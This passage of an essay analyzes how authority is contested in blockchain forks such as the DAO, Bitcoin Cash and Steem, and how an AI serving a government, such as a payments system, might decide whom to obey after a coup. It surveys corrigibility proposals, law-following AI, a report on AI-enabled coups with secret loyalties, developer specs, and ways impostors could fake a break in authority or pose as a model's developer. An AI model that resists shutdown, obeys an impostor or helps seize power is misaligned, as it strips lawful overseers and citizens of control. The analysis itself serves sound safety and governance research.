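Enough miners kept working on the old chain for it to survive as Ethereum Classic. Six days after the fork, Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned the same amount on both chains, and that the Foundation would put its resources into the edited chain, which kept the name Ethereum. The fork had undone the theft only on the edited chain, so the thief still had coins on the old one. Fortune (2016) reported that by September the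 coins on the old chain were worth $119 million in total and the thief held about 5 percent of them.

After the fork, each owner's key also worked on both chains, which caused a problem that church splits had not. A signed order to pay ten ether on one chain was valid on the other, so the recipient could submit it there and collect ten classic coins as well. To prevent this, owners had to move their two holdings into separate accounts.

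### Whether code is final

Ethereum Classic's supporters issued a declaration of independence. They argued that Ethereum had promised to run programs exactly as written, without interference, and that people had invested on that promise. If a majority could reverse one transaction, they argued, no transaction was safe. They also asked who, in a community with members under many different laws and customs, "is to say what is right and wrong?" They objected that the organizers had first called the poll unofficial and then relied on it.

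The declaration's rule, "Code is law," has an exception for fixing faults in the system that everyone shares. The DAO's flaw was in one program running on that system, so the exception doesn't cover it. The declaration is therefore consistent, though someone still has to judge which kind of fault has occurred.

Those who favor correcting the ledger argue that investors had agreed to a fund, and that hardly any of them understood the flaw in its program to be one of the terms. A ledger is useful because it records ownership that people accept. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* traces the idea of a "social layer" to this episode. This layer consists of the participants who stand behind the software and set its priorities. Buterin adds that the ultimate deciding layer is each person's freedom to run any software they like, which would make code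 final only while people choose to keep running it.

That describes who can edit the ledger, but not when they should. Critics said some of the fork's backers stood to gain from it, and The DAO had held about a seventh of all ether, so its investors were unusually well placed to get help. In November 2017 a user accidentally froze about half a million ether in another company's wallets, and Ethereum's users declined to fork again to release it. Corrections also leave someone to decide how to use the proceeds. According to ValueTheMarkets' *Remembering The DAO Hack*, about 75,000 ether that investors never claimed became a security fund worth nearly $220 million in early 2026, and Buterin is among those who govern it.

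Still, opponents of the fork lost less than opponents of most such decisions do, because they could keep the ledger they wanted. Quebec, by contrast, could not keep the old Canadian constitution for itself.

### Which chain keeps the name

Bitcoin's users argued for years about whether to raise the block size limit, then about one megabyte. On 1 August 2017, a group of developers and miners started Bitcoin Cash, which allowed blocks of up to eight megabytes. Everyone who owned bitcoin received the same amount of the new coin as they held in bitcoin. Supporters of Bitcoin Cash said they were the ones keeping to the founder's plan for electronic cash, an argument similar to that of the Free Church minority.

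No tribunal heard the dispute over which coin was Bitcoin. Exchanges listed the new coin, Bitcoin Cash, under a separate name and symbol, and most users and merchants kept calling the old one Bitcoin. Some Bitcoin Cash supporters continued to insist that theirs was the real Bitcoin, but customers who ordered "bitcoin" from an exchange received the old coin.

The unchanged chain kept the name when Bitcoin split, but the edited chain kept it when Ethereum did, so loyalty to the old rules does not explain the results. Mining power fits both cases better, since most miners were on the side that kept the name. But miners earn the coins they mine, so they tend to follow whichever chain buyers value. In May 2017, miners with more than 80 percent of Bitcoin's computing power backed a different plan to double the block size. Its organizers canceled it that November because too few users supported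 it.

### Steem's users leave

Steem is a blockchain that runs a social network and pays coins to the writers of popular posts. Owners who lock up their coins elect 20 "witnesses" to add the blocks, with votes in proportion to their coins. Steemit, the company that built the network, held about 20 percent of the coins by Buterin's account and 30 percent according to *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on organizations of this kind. Users regarded these coins as a fund for developing the network, and relied on an informal understanding that the company would not vote with them.

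In February 2020 Steemit's chairman announced that he had sold the company to Justin Sun, the founder of the rival blockchain Tron. Ten days later the witnesses installed a soft fork that disabled the voting power of the company's coins. The Block's *Tron takeover?* reported that on 2 March three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, locked up more than 42 million coins and helped Sun replace all 20 witnesses. Steemit defended the takeover by calling the soft fork "criminal and illegal" because it had deprived an owner of the use of its property.

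The exchanges had used their customers' deposits to vote for Sun's witnesses. They could do this because they held the keys, as Allen Wu held Arm China's seal, but the customers had not chosen those witnesses. Binance's chief executive said he had mistaken the change for a routine upgrade, and Binance and Huobi soon withdrew their votes.

The new witnesses held office validly under the rules of Steem's own software, so their opponents left. On 20 March they started Hive, a copy of Steem with all its accounts and balances except the coins used in the takeover. CoinDesk's *Steem Hard Forks Today Over Fears of Justin Sun Power Grab* (2020) reported that Binance and Huobi supported the launch. According to ForkLog, Hive also required a 30-day wait before newly locked coins could be used to vote, which would give users time to notice another takeover.

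Not everyone moved to Hive. Ba (2023), in *Analyzing and predicting user cross-chain behavior with temporal multilayer graphs*, counted 206 million posts, votes and other social actions on Hive from the split to January 2021, against 79 million on Steem. Steem had more financial transactions, 10.3 million against 4.0 million. In the later study, Ba and colleagues found that groups whose members often paid one another were more likely to stay on Steem.

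Sun kept his coins on Steem and could still vote with them. His opponents could only build a ledger that left out his coins and hope that other people would use it. Buterin therefore goes too far when he concludes that the company had never really owned its coins because it could not use them as it wished.

### A node that has been offline

All of these users were present when their networks split. Someone who switches on a node after a year has a harder time telling which history is real, a problem Buterin analyzed before Ethereum existed. Under proof of work, forging a false history of that year takes an enormous amount of computing power. Under proof of stake, signing a block takes almost none. The threat of losing a deposit deters cheating only until the owner withdraws it. After that, former owners can sign a different version of the past or sell their old keys to someone who will.

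In the blog post *Proof of Stake*, Buterin (2014) proposed that nodes refuse to revise anything older than a fixed number of blocks, chosen to match how long deposits stay locked. A node that is always online has already seen the true blocks and will ignore a late forgery. A node that has been offline for longer than that needs the hash of a recent block from a source its operator trusts, such as a friend or the software's supplier.

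Buterin called such a system weakly subjective. In an objective system, a newcomer who has only the rules and every published message reaches the same conclusion as everyone else. In a subjective system, the newcomer also needs a lot of information about whom to trust. In a weakly subjective system, the newcomer needs only one extra fact, a valid state of the ledger from fewer than N blocks ago. Edgington (2026) writes in *Part 2* that Ethereum still works this way. A forum post, *PoS Blockchains Require Subjectivity to Reach Consensus*, reports a mathematical proof that proof of stake needs some outside help of this kind.

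Buterin also described a gentler rule, which reduces the weight of a late challenger instead of excluding it. If a rival branch appears when the existing one is n blocks past the point where the two split, the rival's later blocks count for 0.99 to the power n of their normal weight. At 100 blocks, that is about 37 percent, so the rival must grow almost three times as fast to catch up. Under Hume's principle of long possession, a title similarly strengthens with time.

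Bitcoin developers objected that if nodes must ask a friend, the system is only as secure as the friend. Buterin replied that people are good at agreeing about a single fact over months, and that a government able to confuse everyone about last year's block could also confuse them about the rules of Bitcoin. The second point is persuasive, since even a Bitcoin user has to get the software from somewhere. In August 2017, the software a newcomer downloaded determined which chain they saw as valid.

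A recent block from a trusted outside source protects a node against a forged history, but it cannot settle a contested fork, in which both histories are genuine. In late July 2016, an Ethereum Foundation developer and a supporter of Ethereum Classic would each have honestly supplied a different recent block. A payments system restored from a year-old backup after a coup would face both problems. It would need recent information to detect the use of a former minister's stolen password, but that information would not help it identify the legitimate government if its trusted sources had taken sides.

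### Legitimacy as shared expectation

In a 2021 essay in his book, Buterin defines legitimacy as "a pattern of higher-order acceptance," meaning that people accept an outcome and act on it because they expect others to do the same. His example is which side of the road people drive on. Everyone can switch sides together, but a driver who switches alone will crash, however good the reasons.

This is legitimacy in a descriptive sense, and Buterin says an outcome can have it and still be horrible. It resembles Hart's practice of officials more than a moral right to rule, but the people whose practice counts include anyone who runs the software.

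He lists six possible sources of this acceptance: force, continuity with what people accepted before, fairness, a process they already accept, good results, and participation in the choice. These can support different sides. Ethereum Classic could claim continuity, while those who thought the refund fair backed the fork. On Steem, Sun had the voting process on his side, but the users who left thought he had broken a promise.

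Buterin's theory explains why a small signal can matter. He compares institutions to flags that show people when to move together, and Geth's default setting worked the same way. The poll behind it represented very little ether, but users could infer from the default what others would probably install. The theory is less useful to someone who has to choose before expectations have settled. Like the judges who measured effectiveness, that person has to predict what others will do while they are trying to make the same prediction.

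### What copying leaves undivided

Copying the ledger makes agreement less urgent, because two groups with different expectations can each keep a version. This works as long as the thing in dispute is information. When Ethereum adopted proof of stake in 2022, some miners kept a copy of the old chain running, which duplicated every digital dollar on the ledger. Circle, a company that redeems one type of digital dollar for real dollars, had already announced that it would honor only the coins on the new chain, because it held one dollar for each coin and could not redeem both copies.

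An AI model's weights are information too. Each of the two ministers could have a copy of the payments system, and each copy could obey its own minister. Neither minister would have to persuade the other to give up the system, as the two sides of a divided parish must with a church building. But both copies would order payments from the same account. If it held $100 million and each copy ordered payments of $80 million, the central bank could not carry out both orders in full and would have to decide whom to obey. The copies might also share a signing key, in which case the signature would not show which minister had given an order.

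Copying is not neutral between the claimants either, because a usurper who copies a model gets much of an accountant's skill without needing an accountant willing to work for him. He keeps that benefit even though the lawful government still has its own copy.

Weapons are more dangerous than money. A bank can hold a disputed payment until a court decides, but if two claimants each control a copy of an AI system that can launch the same missile, neither can stop the other from firing it. The Soviet republics avoided that at Alma-Ata by putting their strategic weapons under one commander.

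## Rules proposed for an AI whose principal is gone

The leaders who met at Alma-Ata could agree on one commander for the nuclear weapons before anyone had to give an order. The finance ministry's payments system may have to respond to two ministers within the hour, so it needs a rule written in advance. Researchers and AI companies have begun to propose such rules. Most of the proposals address other problems, such as an AI with faulty goals or a president who orders something illegal, and only partly cover cases where the principal has fallen or is divided.

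### The corrigible agent

An AI is corrigible if it helps the people it works for to find and fix its mistakes, including by switching it off. One detailed proposal would make corrigibility an AI's only aim and includes a rule for the principal's death.

Under that rule, if the principal has died and named a successor or interim replacement, the agent becomes corrigible to that person. Otherwise it quickly writes a note explaining that it has no principal, in case it is mistaken about the death. It then finishes the order it was carrying out and goes dormant. It does the same if the principal has been missing for a long time without explanation.

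The reasoning is that the agent may have flaws it cannot see. After the principal's death, nobody is left to correct them, so the longer the agent stays active, the more damage it may do. Under American agency law, the authority of a company's agent similarly ends when the company ceases to exist, unless the law supplies a successor.

Finishing the current order is simple for an agent with one letter to deliver, but the payments system's order to pay salaries every month has no end. If the system completes only the payroll it has started, the soldiers on both sides get one more month's wages.

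The rule also needs a test for death. A president who has fled or is held by soldiers is alive but may be unable to give orders freely. The proposal lists the definition of death among its open problems, along with how easily an agent could be mistaken about who its principal is.

### Two principals who disagree

The same proposal includes several stories about a household AI whose owner has told it to serve his friend as well, so the two men together are its principal. The friend wants it to mass-produce a new drug, but the owner forbids this. The AI can't obey both, so it considers itself free to obey either. It refuses to make the drug because refusing has fewer unexpected consequences.

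One night, while the owner is asleep, the friend tells the agent to stop treating the owner as a principal. The agent declines because the owner would lose the power to correct it, and it would do so only if the owner understood and agreed. The friend then orders the agent to shut down so that he can change its mind himself. The agent shouts to wake the owner, warns him that a coup is under way and asks the friend whether he is sure. When the friend insists, the agent shuts down and leaves the two men to settle the matter.

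Under this rule, the ministry's payments system would warn the president's minister and then let the general's engineers switch it off or retrain it to obey the general. The argument for accepting this risk is that an AI that resists shutdown whenever it suspects a coup will also resist when it is mistaken, or when a flaw biases it toward staying on. The warning is then the only protection, and it helps only if people can act on it in time. In Seoul in 2024, lawmakers took about two and a half hours to vote down martial law.

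Choosing the order with fewer consequences works less well in the case of the two ministers than in the drug case, because either paying the army or not paying it could change who wins.

The author also leaves open whether a team can be a principal and what an agent should do when a principal contradicts itself. A related question is why a principal's later command should outweigh its earlier one. If the state is the payments system's principal, a general's order that contradicts the president's earlier one looks like one principal reversing its own order.

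### Obeying the law instead of a person

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents, especially those in government, be designed to obey the law as well as the people they serve. They would refuse illegal orders, at least those that violate core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The paper contrasts them with "AI henchmen," which obey the law only when breaking it might get their principals into trouble. The threat of punishment does not deter software as it does a human official, so designers have to build the restraint in. The model is Hart's official, who treats the law as a standard for her own conduct.

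The agent still has to work out what the law requires. If it relied entirely on its own reading, it might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and threaten the stability of the legal order by acting on it. O’Keefe and colleagues therefore consider having the agent predict how a court would rule.

The proposal would restrict what the agent may consider when it predicts whether its conduct is legal. The agent could not reason that its conduct is legal because it could bribe a judge, hide the evidence or persuade the president to issue a pardon. American federal judges face a similar restriction when they must apply state law and the precedents are unclear. They predict how the state's highest court would decide, but it would be improper to count on a corrupt justice's vote.

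Even in quiet times, an AI cannot always rely on predicting how a court would rule, because many rules that bind the executive are unlikely ever to come before one. An American president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether AI agents could be required to reject them. A president who dissolved parliament would almost certainly issue an opinion that he was entitled to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that a single trial judge could change the behavior of every law-following AI at once, and suggest that randomly chosen panels of judges hear such disputes first.

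They do not want perfect obedience either, partly because legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. A system that accepted only lawful changes would have rejected India's constitution in 1950, but one that relied on predictions of Indian judges' decisions would probably have accepted it.

### When the courts are divided or replaced

That advantage becomes a weakness when someone replaces the judges. In 2009 Fiji's president dismissed every judge the day after the Court of Appeal ruled against the government. An AI that predicted the sitting judges' decisions would have had to refuse that government's orders after the ruling. Once new judges took office, it would probably have obeyed the orders, even though nobody had answered the old judges' reasons.

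One fix would extend the restriction on bribery so that an agent could not count on a general replacing a judge, just as it may not count on corrupting one. The agent would instead predict what the last lawfully appointed judges would have decided. But someone would have to determine which appointments were lawful. Guaidó's and Maduro's supporters disagreed about this kind of question when they argued over whether to trust Venezuela's highest court. The fix would also become less useful over time, because a court that ceased to exist twenty years ago offers little guidance on disputes over newer laws.

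If two rival courts are sitting, the agent has to choose between them before it can predict a ruling. A federal judge in the United States knows which state's highest court she has to follow, but an AI working for a Rhodesian ministry in 1968 would have had to choose between the Privy Council in London and the local courts. That choice would have settled whether Smith's government was lawful. A random panel of judges would not have helped, because the two sides would first have had to agree on whose judges were eligible.

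### Refusing to help seize power

A ban on helping with coups avoids some of these difficulties because it does not require the AI to name the rightful ruler. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, recommends such a ban. It argues that even dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, and that leaders could replace them with AI systems loyal only to one person. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into a system, or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves.

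Forethought wants developers to write the ban into their published rules for models and into contracts with governments. Systems should also follow the law, and those that do AI research should refuse to help anyone get around security or insert secret loyalties.

In one of its scenarios, a military confronting a rival power buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders, including ones that could enable a coup. In another scenario, a popular president deploys AI across the executive branch with only minimal legal checks, and the courts allow it. Putting the law first would prevent the robots from following illegal orders, but it would do less to constrain the president because the courts have approved his plan.

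The ban works best on the first night of a coup from above. An AI in Seoul could have refused to help blockade the National Assembly while still accepting Yoon as president. The ban gets harder to apply once each side accuses the other of a coup. If parliament asks for the president's office to be cut off from the payments system, it may be defending the constitution or trying to take over the executive. An AI that refuses both sides treats the lawful government and the usurper alike, and it still has to decide whose routine orders to carry out.

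### What developers tell their models

Developers' published rules mostly concern human control in general. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the document still divides control among known parties (OpenAI, developers and users).

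Under a new section on oversight in OpenAI's Model Spec, models should support correction and shutdown. Mowshowitz adds that they should report any evidence that oversight has been compromised, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, notes that they must not evade monitoring. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

OpenAI has taken some broad positions on who may legitimately hold control. In the 2025 edition, it committed itself to keeping humanity in control of AI and to not letting anyone use its models to erode participation in civic processes, and the revision left those commitments unchanged. In March 2026 it came out against AI whose control lies "in the hands of a few". Two of its founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*,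 calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These positions help an AI choose between people and machines, or between many people and a few, but not between the two ministers, who are both people and each say they speak for the whole country.

The additions that OpenAI announced in October deal with context, oversight and human agency, not with a principal that has fallen or split. The nearest provision appears to be the one on compromised oversight, which calls for raising an alarm but does not identify a successor. The 2025 edition also told models to default to inaction if two of the highest-ranking rules conflict. This resembles dormancy, but it applies to conflicts between rules. A dispute between ministers would fall under the general call for good judgment. The revised document also warns that a model which "privately decides" what society should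 choose undermines human agency.

The highest-ranking instructions in OpenAI's Model Spec come only from the Spec itself. If OpenAI's board split, as Arm China's management did, both factions could publish a Spec. A model would presumably follow the one it was trained on, so control of the training computers would matter more than the better legal claim.

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page document published in September 2026, centers on human control and is meant to guide Microsoft's models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Microsoft opened the draft to public consultation. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reported that models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These duties settle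 a disagreement between a person and a model, but not which of two people may order the shutdown.

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, a model should stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has displaced the people who normally direct it, for example by stealing its weights. Even then, it should not deceive anyone, sabotage their work or resist being shut down. Theft is a fairly clear trigger for this rule. The constitution otherwise gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say on safety, which assumes that people can tell which processes are official.

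### Who has the last word while everyone is lawful

The US government has challenged the idea that a developer should have any such say over a model the government uses. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defense work. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026, and that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case.

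The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. But in August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

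Neither side is a usurper, and both accept the authority of the courts hearing their dispute. But the power that worries the Pentagon, a developer's ability to retrain or disconnect a government's AI, would also matter after a coup. The developer could decide which of two rival ministers still has a working payments system. A foreign developer that did so would in effect be recognizing a government, which the Bank of England was reluctant to do in the dispute over Venezuela's gold. But if the developer lacks this power, whoever captures the ministry's computers faces one less obstacle.

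The government's objection would also apply to a successor rule. A state that will not let a supplier limit its use of a model is unlikely to let the supplier decide whom the model obeys if the state's leaders lose power. Such a rule would probably have to come from the state's own law, and the ministers in office would then have a say in its wording.

### One crisis under five rules

Suppose a president dissolves parliament without the constitutional power to do so. The country's top court declares the dissolution void that evening. Some army units hold the capital for the president, while others support parliament from the second-largest city.

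The monthly payroll is due. The president's finance minister tells the payments system to stop paying members of parliament and to send a bonus to the units in the capital. The speaker of parliament tells the system to freeze the budget of the president's office. The annual budget parliament passed last year provides for neither the bonus nor the freeze.

| Rule | What the system checks | What it does in the first days | How it can go wrong |
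|---|---|---|---|
| Effective control | Who is generally obeyed | Finds no winner while the army is split; if it has to choose, it may favor the president because he holds the capital | Its own payments help produce the winner |
| Legal continuity | The constitution and the budget law | Pays the normal payroll, including members of parliament and all soldiers; refuses the bonus and the freeze | Goes on paying the troops who enforce the dissolution |
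| Court prediction | How the top court would rule | Keeps paying members of parliament, because the court has ruled; has to guess about the bonus and the freeze | The president replaces the judges and the prediction reverses |
| Named successor | Whether the event that triggers succession has happened | Obeys the president if the clause covers only death or absence; obeys the successor if a court ruling against him is enough | The drafters had a different crisis in mind |
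| Dormancy | Whether it still knows whom it serves | Finishes the payroll it has started, announces that it is stopping, and stops | Hospitals go unpaid, and the side with more cash gains |

The court voided one act of the president but did not remove him, so under legal continuity he can still give lawful orders on everything else. In Peru in 2022, a finding that Castillo had broken the constitution was not enough to put his vice president in office without a vote of Congress.

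Legal continuity gives the fullest instructions here, mainly because the violation is clear. It would have been less useful in Peru in 2019, when both the president and Congress could argue that the constitution supported them. Court prediction gives much the same answers as long as the judges stay in office, and it can resolve an unclear text better than an AI's own reading.

The named-successor rule depends more than the others on how it is worded. A clause that transfers authority after a court ruling would stop the bonus, but it would also give one person control of the whole treasury while the president is still legally in office. If the clause applies only when the president dies, the system would keep obeying a president whose central act the court has voided.

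Dormancy is the only one of the five rules that keeps a usurper from using the system, at least until someone restarts it. The harm from the interruption depends on whether people can do the work by hand. A ministry can survive a month without the system if it still has payroll clerks, but if it dismissed them years ago, its rulers would be under pressure to restart the system on any terms.

### When recognition creates control

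The rule of effective control is circular for AI systems that do much of a government's work, because whether a claimant has control depends partly on whether those systems obey. The Rhodesian judges faced the same problem to a lesser degree, since a few judges are a small part of a state. The claim about AI is an inference from a premise that O'Keefe and colleagues share with Forethought, that a would-be dictator needs the cooperation of the people who do the state's work.

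A simplified example shows how much the share of work matters. Suppose a side controls the government if it directs more than half of the government's work. People do 80 percent of the work, and AI systems that all follow the same rule do the other 20 percent. The people who do 45 percent of the human work obey the president, and the rest obey parliament.

People then give the president 36 percent of all the government's work and parliament 44 percent, so neither side has a majority. The AI systems do the other 20 percent, so whichever side they obey gets a majority, with 56 percent for the president or 64 percent for parliament. In either case, they can report that they correctly identified the side in control.

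Whichever side the AI chooses will have effective control as long as the president's share of the people is between 37.5 and 62.5 percent. If AI does half the work, this is true however the people divide, unless they are unanimous. The rule of effective control then no longer measures anything, and the outcome may depend on something as small as which minister's message arrived first.

Predicting a court's ruling can indirectly have the same flaw. The judges Munir in Pakistan and Beadle in Rhodesia asked whether the new rulers were, or would remain, in control. To predict such a ruling, an AI would have to predict who would win, and its own obedience would affect who won. O'Keefe and colleagues ask what an agent may assume about its influence on a court's decision, and give examples of misconduct such as bribery and perjury. The payments system could influence the decision without misconduct,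 by paying one side's soldiers on time.

Legal continuity is less exposed to the system's own payments, because last year's budget law has the same wording whoever the system pays. A constitution's meaning may still change if courts later accept the winner's reading of it, but that takes longer than running a payroll.

Excluding the AI's own obedience, and that of other AI systems, from the evidence of control would partly solve the problem. In the example, the systems would count only people and find that parliament leads by 55 to 45. But people's obedience depends partly on who pays them, so after a month of payments the human evidence would also reflect the AI's earlier choice. The best evidence would come from the days before the system did anything for either side, but that is also when the least evidence would be available.

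Buying AI from several suppliers might also help. Forethought recommends this for military systems so that no single person can direct enough of them to stage a coup. If the systems followed different rules, they would also not all move to one side at once, much as ten thousand clerks in a ministry would not. But they could end up serving opposite sides, with one supplier's system paying the units in the capital while another's refuses to send them fuel.

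## Staging a false break in authority

Each of the five rules for the payments system responds to an event, such as an army changing sides, a court ruling or a president's death. Anyone who can make the system register a false event gets the same result as if it had happened. A system that always followed one minister's orders would give nobody a reason to try this, but it would keep following his orders after he lost office. A rule for breaks in authority fixes that problem but gives people a reason to fake a break.

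The best way to fake a break in authority depends on the rule the system uses to recognize authority. If the system follows whoever has effective control, a faker would invent troop movements and cheering crowds. If it predicts court rulings, he would forge a judgment. If it follows a named successor, he would falsely report the incumbent's death or resignation. If it goes dormant when authority is unclear, two contradictory orders may be enough.

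### Three aims

Some impostors want the system to accept them as its new principal. They have to convince it both that the old principal is gone and that they are the lawful successor. The reward is large, since someone who passes for the finance minister can send the country's reserves to their own account.

An invading army gains if the system wrongly concludes that the president has resigned and therefore ignores his ministers' orders to pay for ammunition. The army doesn't need the system to obey it, so it doesn't have to supply a successor.

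A saboteur may just want to switch the system off. If the system goes dormant when it can no longer determine which authority to obey, he can do this by creating enough doubt about who governs, without having to prove anything.

A defense against one of these aims can make another easier to achieve. Suppose the system demands very strong proof before it accepts a new minister, and goes dormant whenever a claim is unresolved. An impostor will find it hard to take over, but even a mediocre forgery could leave a claim unresolved and stop pensions for the whole country.

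### The captain of Köpenick

On 16 October 1906 Wilhelm Voigt, a shoemaker with a long criminal record, put on a captain's uniform and stopped two groups of soldiers coming off guard duty in Berlin. As Schneider recounts in *The Captain of Köpenick and the Uniform Fantasies of German Militarism* (2022), Voigt said he had orders from the kaiser and took ten of the soldiers to Köpenick, a town on the city's southeastern edge, where they occupied the town hall. He arrested the mayor and other officials, sent them to Berlin under guard, and left with 3,557 marks from the cash box.

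The soldiers had to obey any officer in the army, including one they had never seen, and could go to prison for arguing with him. Under an 1855 royal order, the police were to accept an officer's uniform as sufficient proof of his rank. Generals had also talked for years about a coup against Germany's elected politicians, so the army arresting a mayor seemed strange but possible. One local newspaper reported the arrest as genuine and reasoned that the matter must be serious, since nothing like it had ever happened.

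The mayor, Georg Langerhans, was a lawyer, and he asked more than once to see a written order. "These troops here are my authorization!" Voigt replied. Langerhans noticed that Voigt's uniform did not meet regulations, but he didn't pursue it. The treasurer wanted to consult the mayor before closing the accounts, but gave in when Voigt threatened to arrest him.

The ten soldiers and the local police at the town hall all acted as if the captain's orders were real, but they had relied on his uniform and manner, so their cooperation gave an official there almost no further evidence that the orders were genuine. Members of the town council contacted the authorities in Berlin only after Voigt had gone, and the people they reached at first thought the question was a joke. According to the historian Benjamin Carter Hett, the arrested officials learned when they arrived at the Berlin guardhouse that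 the kaiser had given no such order.

Voigt claimed to speak for the kaiser, whom everyone in the building already accepted as ruler, so he did not have to prove that a new ruler had taken power. An impostor could similarly tell the payments system that the president had suspended the finance minister and sent the impostor to take over.

### A sick president and a false surrender

Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view for more than two months. His government then released a video of his New Year's address. He moved stiffly and blinked about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the usual rate. Some opponents called the video a deepfake, meaning one made or altered with AI.

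Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) explains why critics suspected a cover-up. If the authorities had found Bongo unfit to govern, the constitution would have made the president of the Senate interim leader and required an election within 60 days, possibly before Bongo's party had a candidate ready. Incumbents therefore have a reason to hide a vacancy under such a succession rule, just as outsiders have a reason to fake one.

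On 7 January 2019, soldiers in Gabon took over the state broadcaster and announced a "national restoration council". DW reported that they said President Ali Bongo's video address at New Year had "reinforced doubts" about his ability to do his job. That complaint would hold even if the video was real. Loyal forces ended the coup within hours.

Later forensic analysis of the video found no sign of manipulation, according to MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019). MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes Bongo's appearance to makeup, poor health and cosmetic surgery. The video was therefore probably genuine, but it failed to reassure people. Even proof that Bongo had recorded it would not have shown whether he could govern.

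A much cruder fake appeared in Ukraine on 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) describes how hackers put messages on a television channel's news ticker saying that President Volodymyr Zelensky had fled Kyiv. According to The Decoder's *Possible Zelenskyy Deepfake*, a deepfake that circulated the same day showed him apparently resigning and telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. Whoever made it wanted soldiers to abandon their principal but offered them no new one.

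The Zelensky deepfake failed quickly. The government had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might be coming, according to WIRED's *A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be* (2022), and Zelensky soon posted a video of his own. John Scott-Railton, who studies disinformation, told Fortune (2022) that the deepfake was unconvincing and that the president "could reply fast". Better software can make a deepfake convincing, and a president cannot reply fast if plotters are holding him or control the channels he would use.

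### One report in ten thousand

False reports of coups are common, though real coups are rare. *When Are Coups Fake News?* (Chin 2020) reports that 2018 was the first year since the Second World War without a verified coup attempt. Chin's dataset leaves out 27 events because of credible concerns that they were staged. Incumbents stage crises too. In 1972 the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, fabricated an attempt on his defense minister's life and used it to declare martial law.

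A false report of a coup no longer requires a plot. In December 2025, an AI-generated video of a coup in Paris drew more than 12 million views, according to Euronews' *Paris taken by a coup* (2025). Misbar (2025) reported that an African leader wrote to President Emmanuel Macron to ask what was happening in France. The video's teenage creator said he only wanted to show off his technical skills, according to LBC.

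Rare events are hard to verify, even with an accurate test. Suppose that one in 10,000 reports of a break is genuine, and that the payments system checks reports with a test that passes 99 percent of genuine ones and 1 percent of false ones. Out of a million reports, 100 are genuine and 999,900 are false. The test passes 99 of the genuine reports and 9,999 of the false ones. A report that passes is therefore almost certainly false, because its chance of being genuine has risen about a hundredfold but is still only 99 in 10,098, or about 1 percent.

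Further checks help a great deal if they are independent, meaning that a fake that passes one check is no more likely than other fakes to pass the next. A delay can serve as another check. The table assumes that during a two-day wait someone disproves nine out of ten of the remaining false reports and none of the genuine ones.

| What a report must pass | Genuine reports accepted (of 100) | False reports accepted (of 999,900) | Chance that an accepted report is genuine |
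|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| One check and a two-day wait | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two independent checks | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| Two independent checks and a two-day wait | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Any two of three independent checks | almost 100 | 298 | 25% |
| All three independent checks | 97 | 1 | 99% |
| Three copies of one model, all agreeing | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

A system that requires all three checks would ignore three in every hundred genuine breaks. One that accepts any two would miss almost none, but it would act on three false reports for every genuine one.

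The last row assumes that the three copies read the same evidence and make the same mistakes. A fake that fools one copy then fools them all, as happened with the soldiers and police in Köpenick, so a unanimous vote by a thousand copies is no stronger evidence than the opinion of one. Systems that look separate may also share a hidden flaw. Forethought warns that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems.

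A second check helps much less when it is only partly independent of the first. If half of the fakes that pass the first check also pass the second, the two checks together raise the chance that a report is genuine to only about 2 percent, instead of the 50 percent that fully independent checks would give. Two models from different companies could easily accept that many of the same fakes if both rely on the same news agency.

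These figures are also too favorable if the faker knows how the checks work, because he will design his report to pass them. If one fake in ten gets past each of three independent checks, the 99 percent in the table falls to about 9 percent.

The starting rate also changes with events. When tanks are already in the capital, perhaps one report in ten is genuine, and a report that passes a single check is then 92 percent likely to be true. Fakers can exploit this by waiting for a real crisis. The false surrender came during an invasion, when it was easier to believe that a president had fled.

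### What current models accept

An accuracy of 99 percent is probably too high an estimate for a model that has only a conversation to go on. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) found that some models came to treat a user as their developer without authenticated evidence, though models differed sharply. One of Alibaba's Qwen models welcomed the user back and offered to help with the code.

As the paper also points out, a mistaken belief of this kind does not by itself give the user new powers. If the bank's software requires a valid key before it moves money, it doesn't matter much whom the model thinks it is talking to. The belief becomes dangerous when the model itself decides whose orders to carry out, as it would under most of the five rules.

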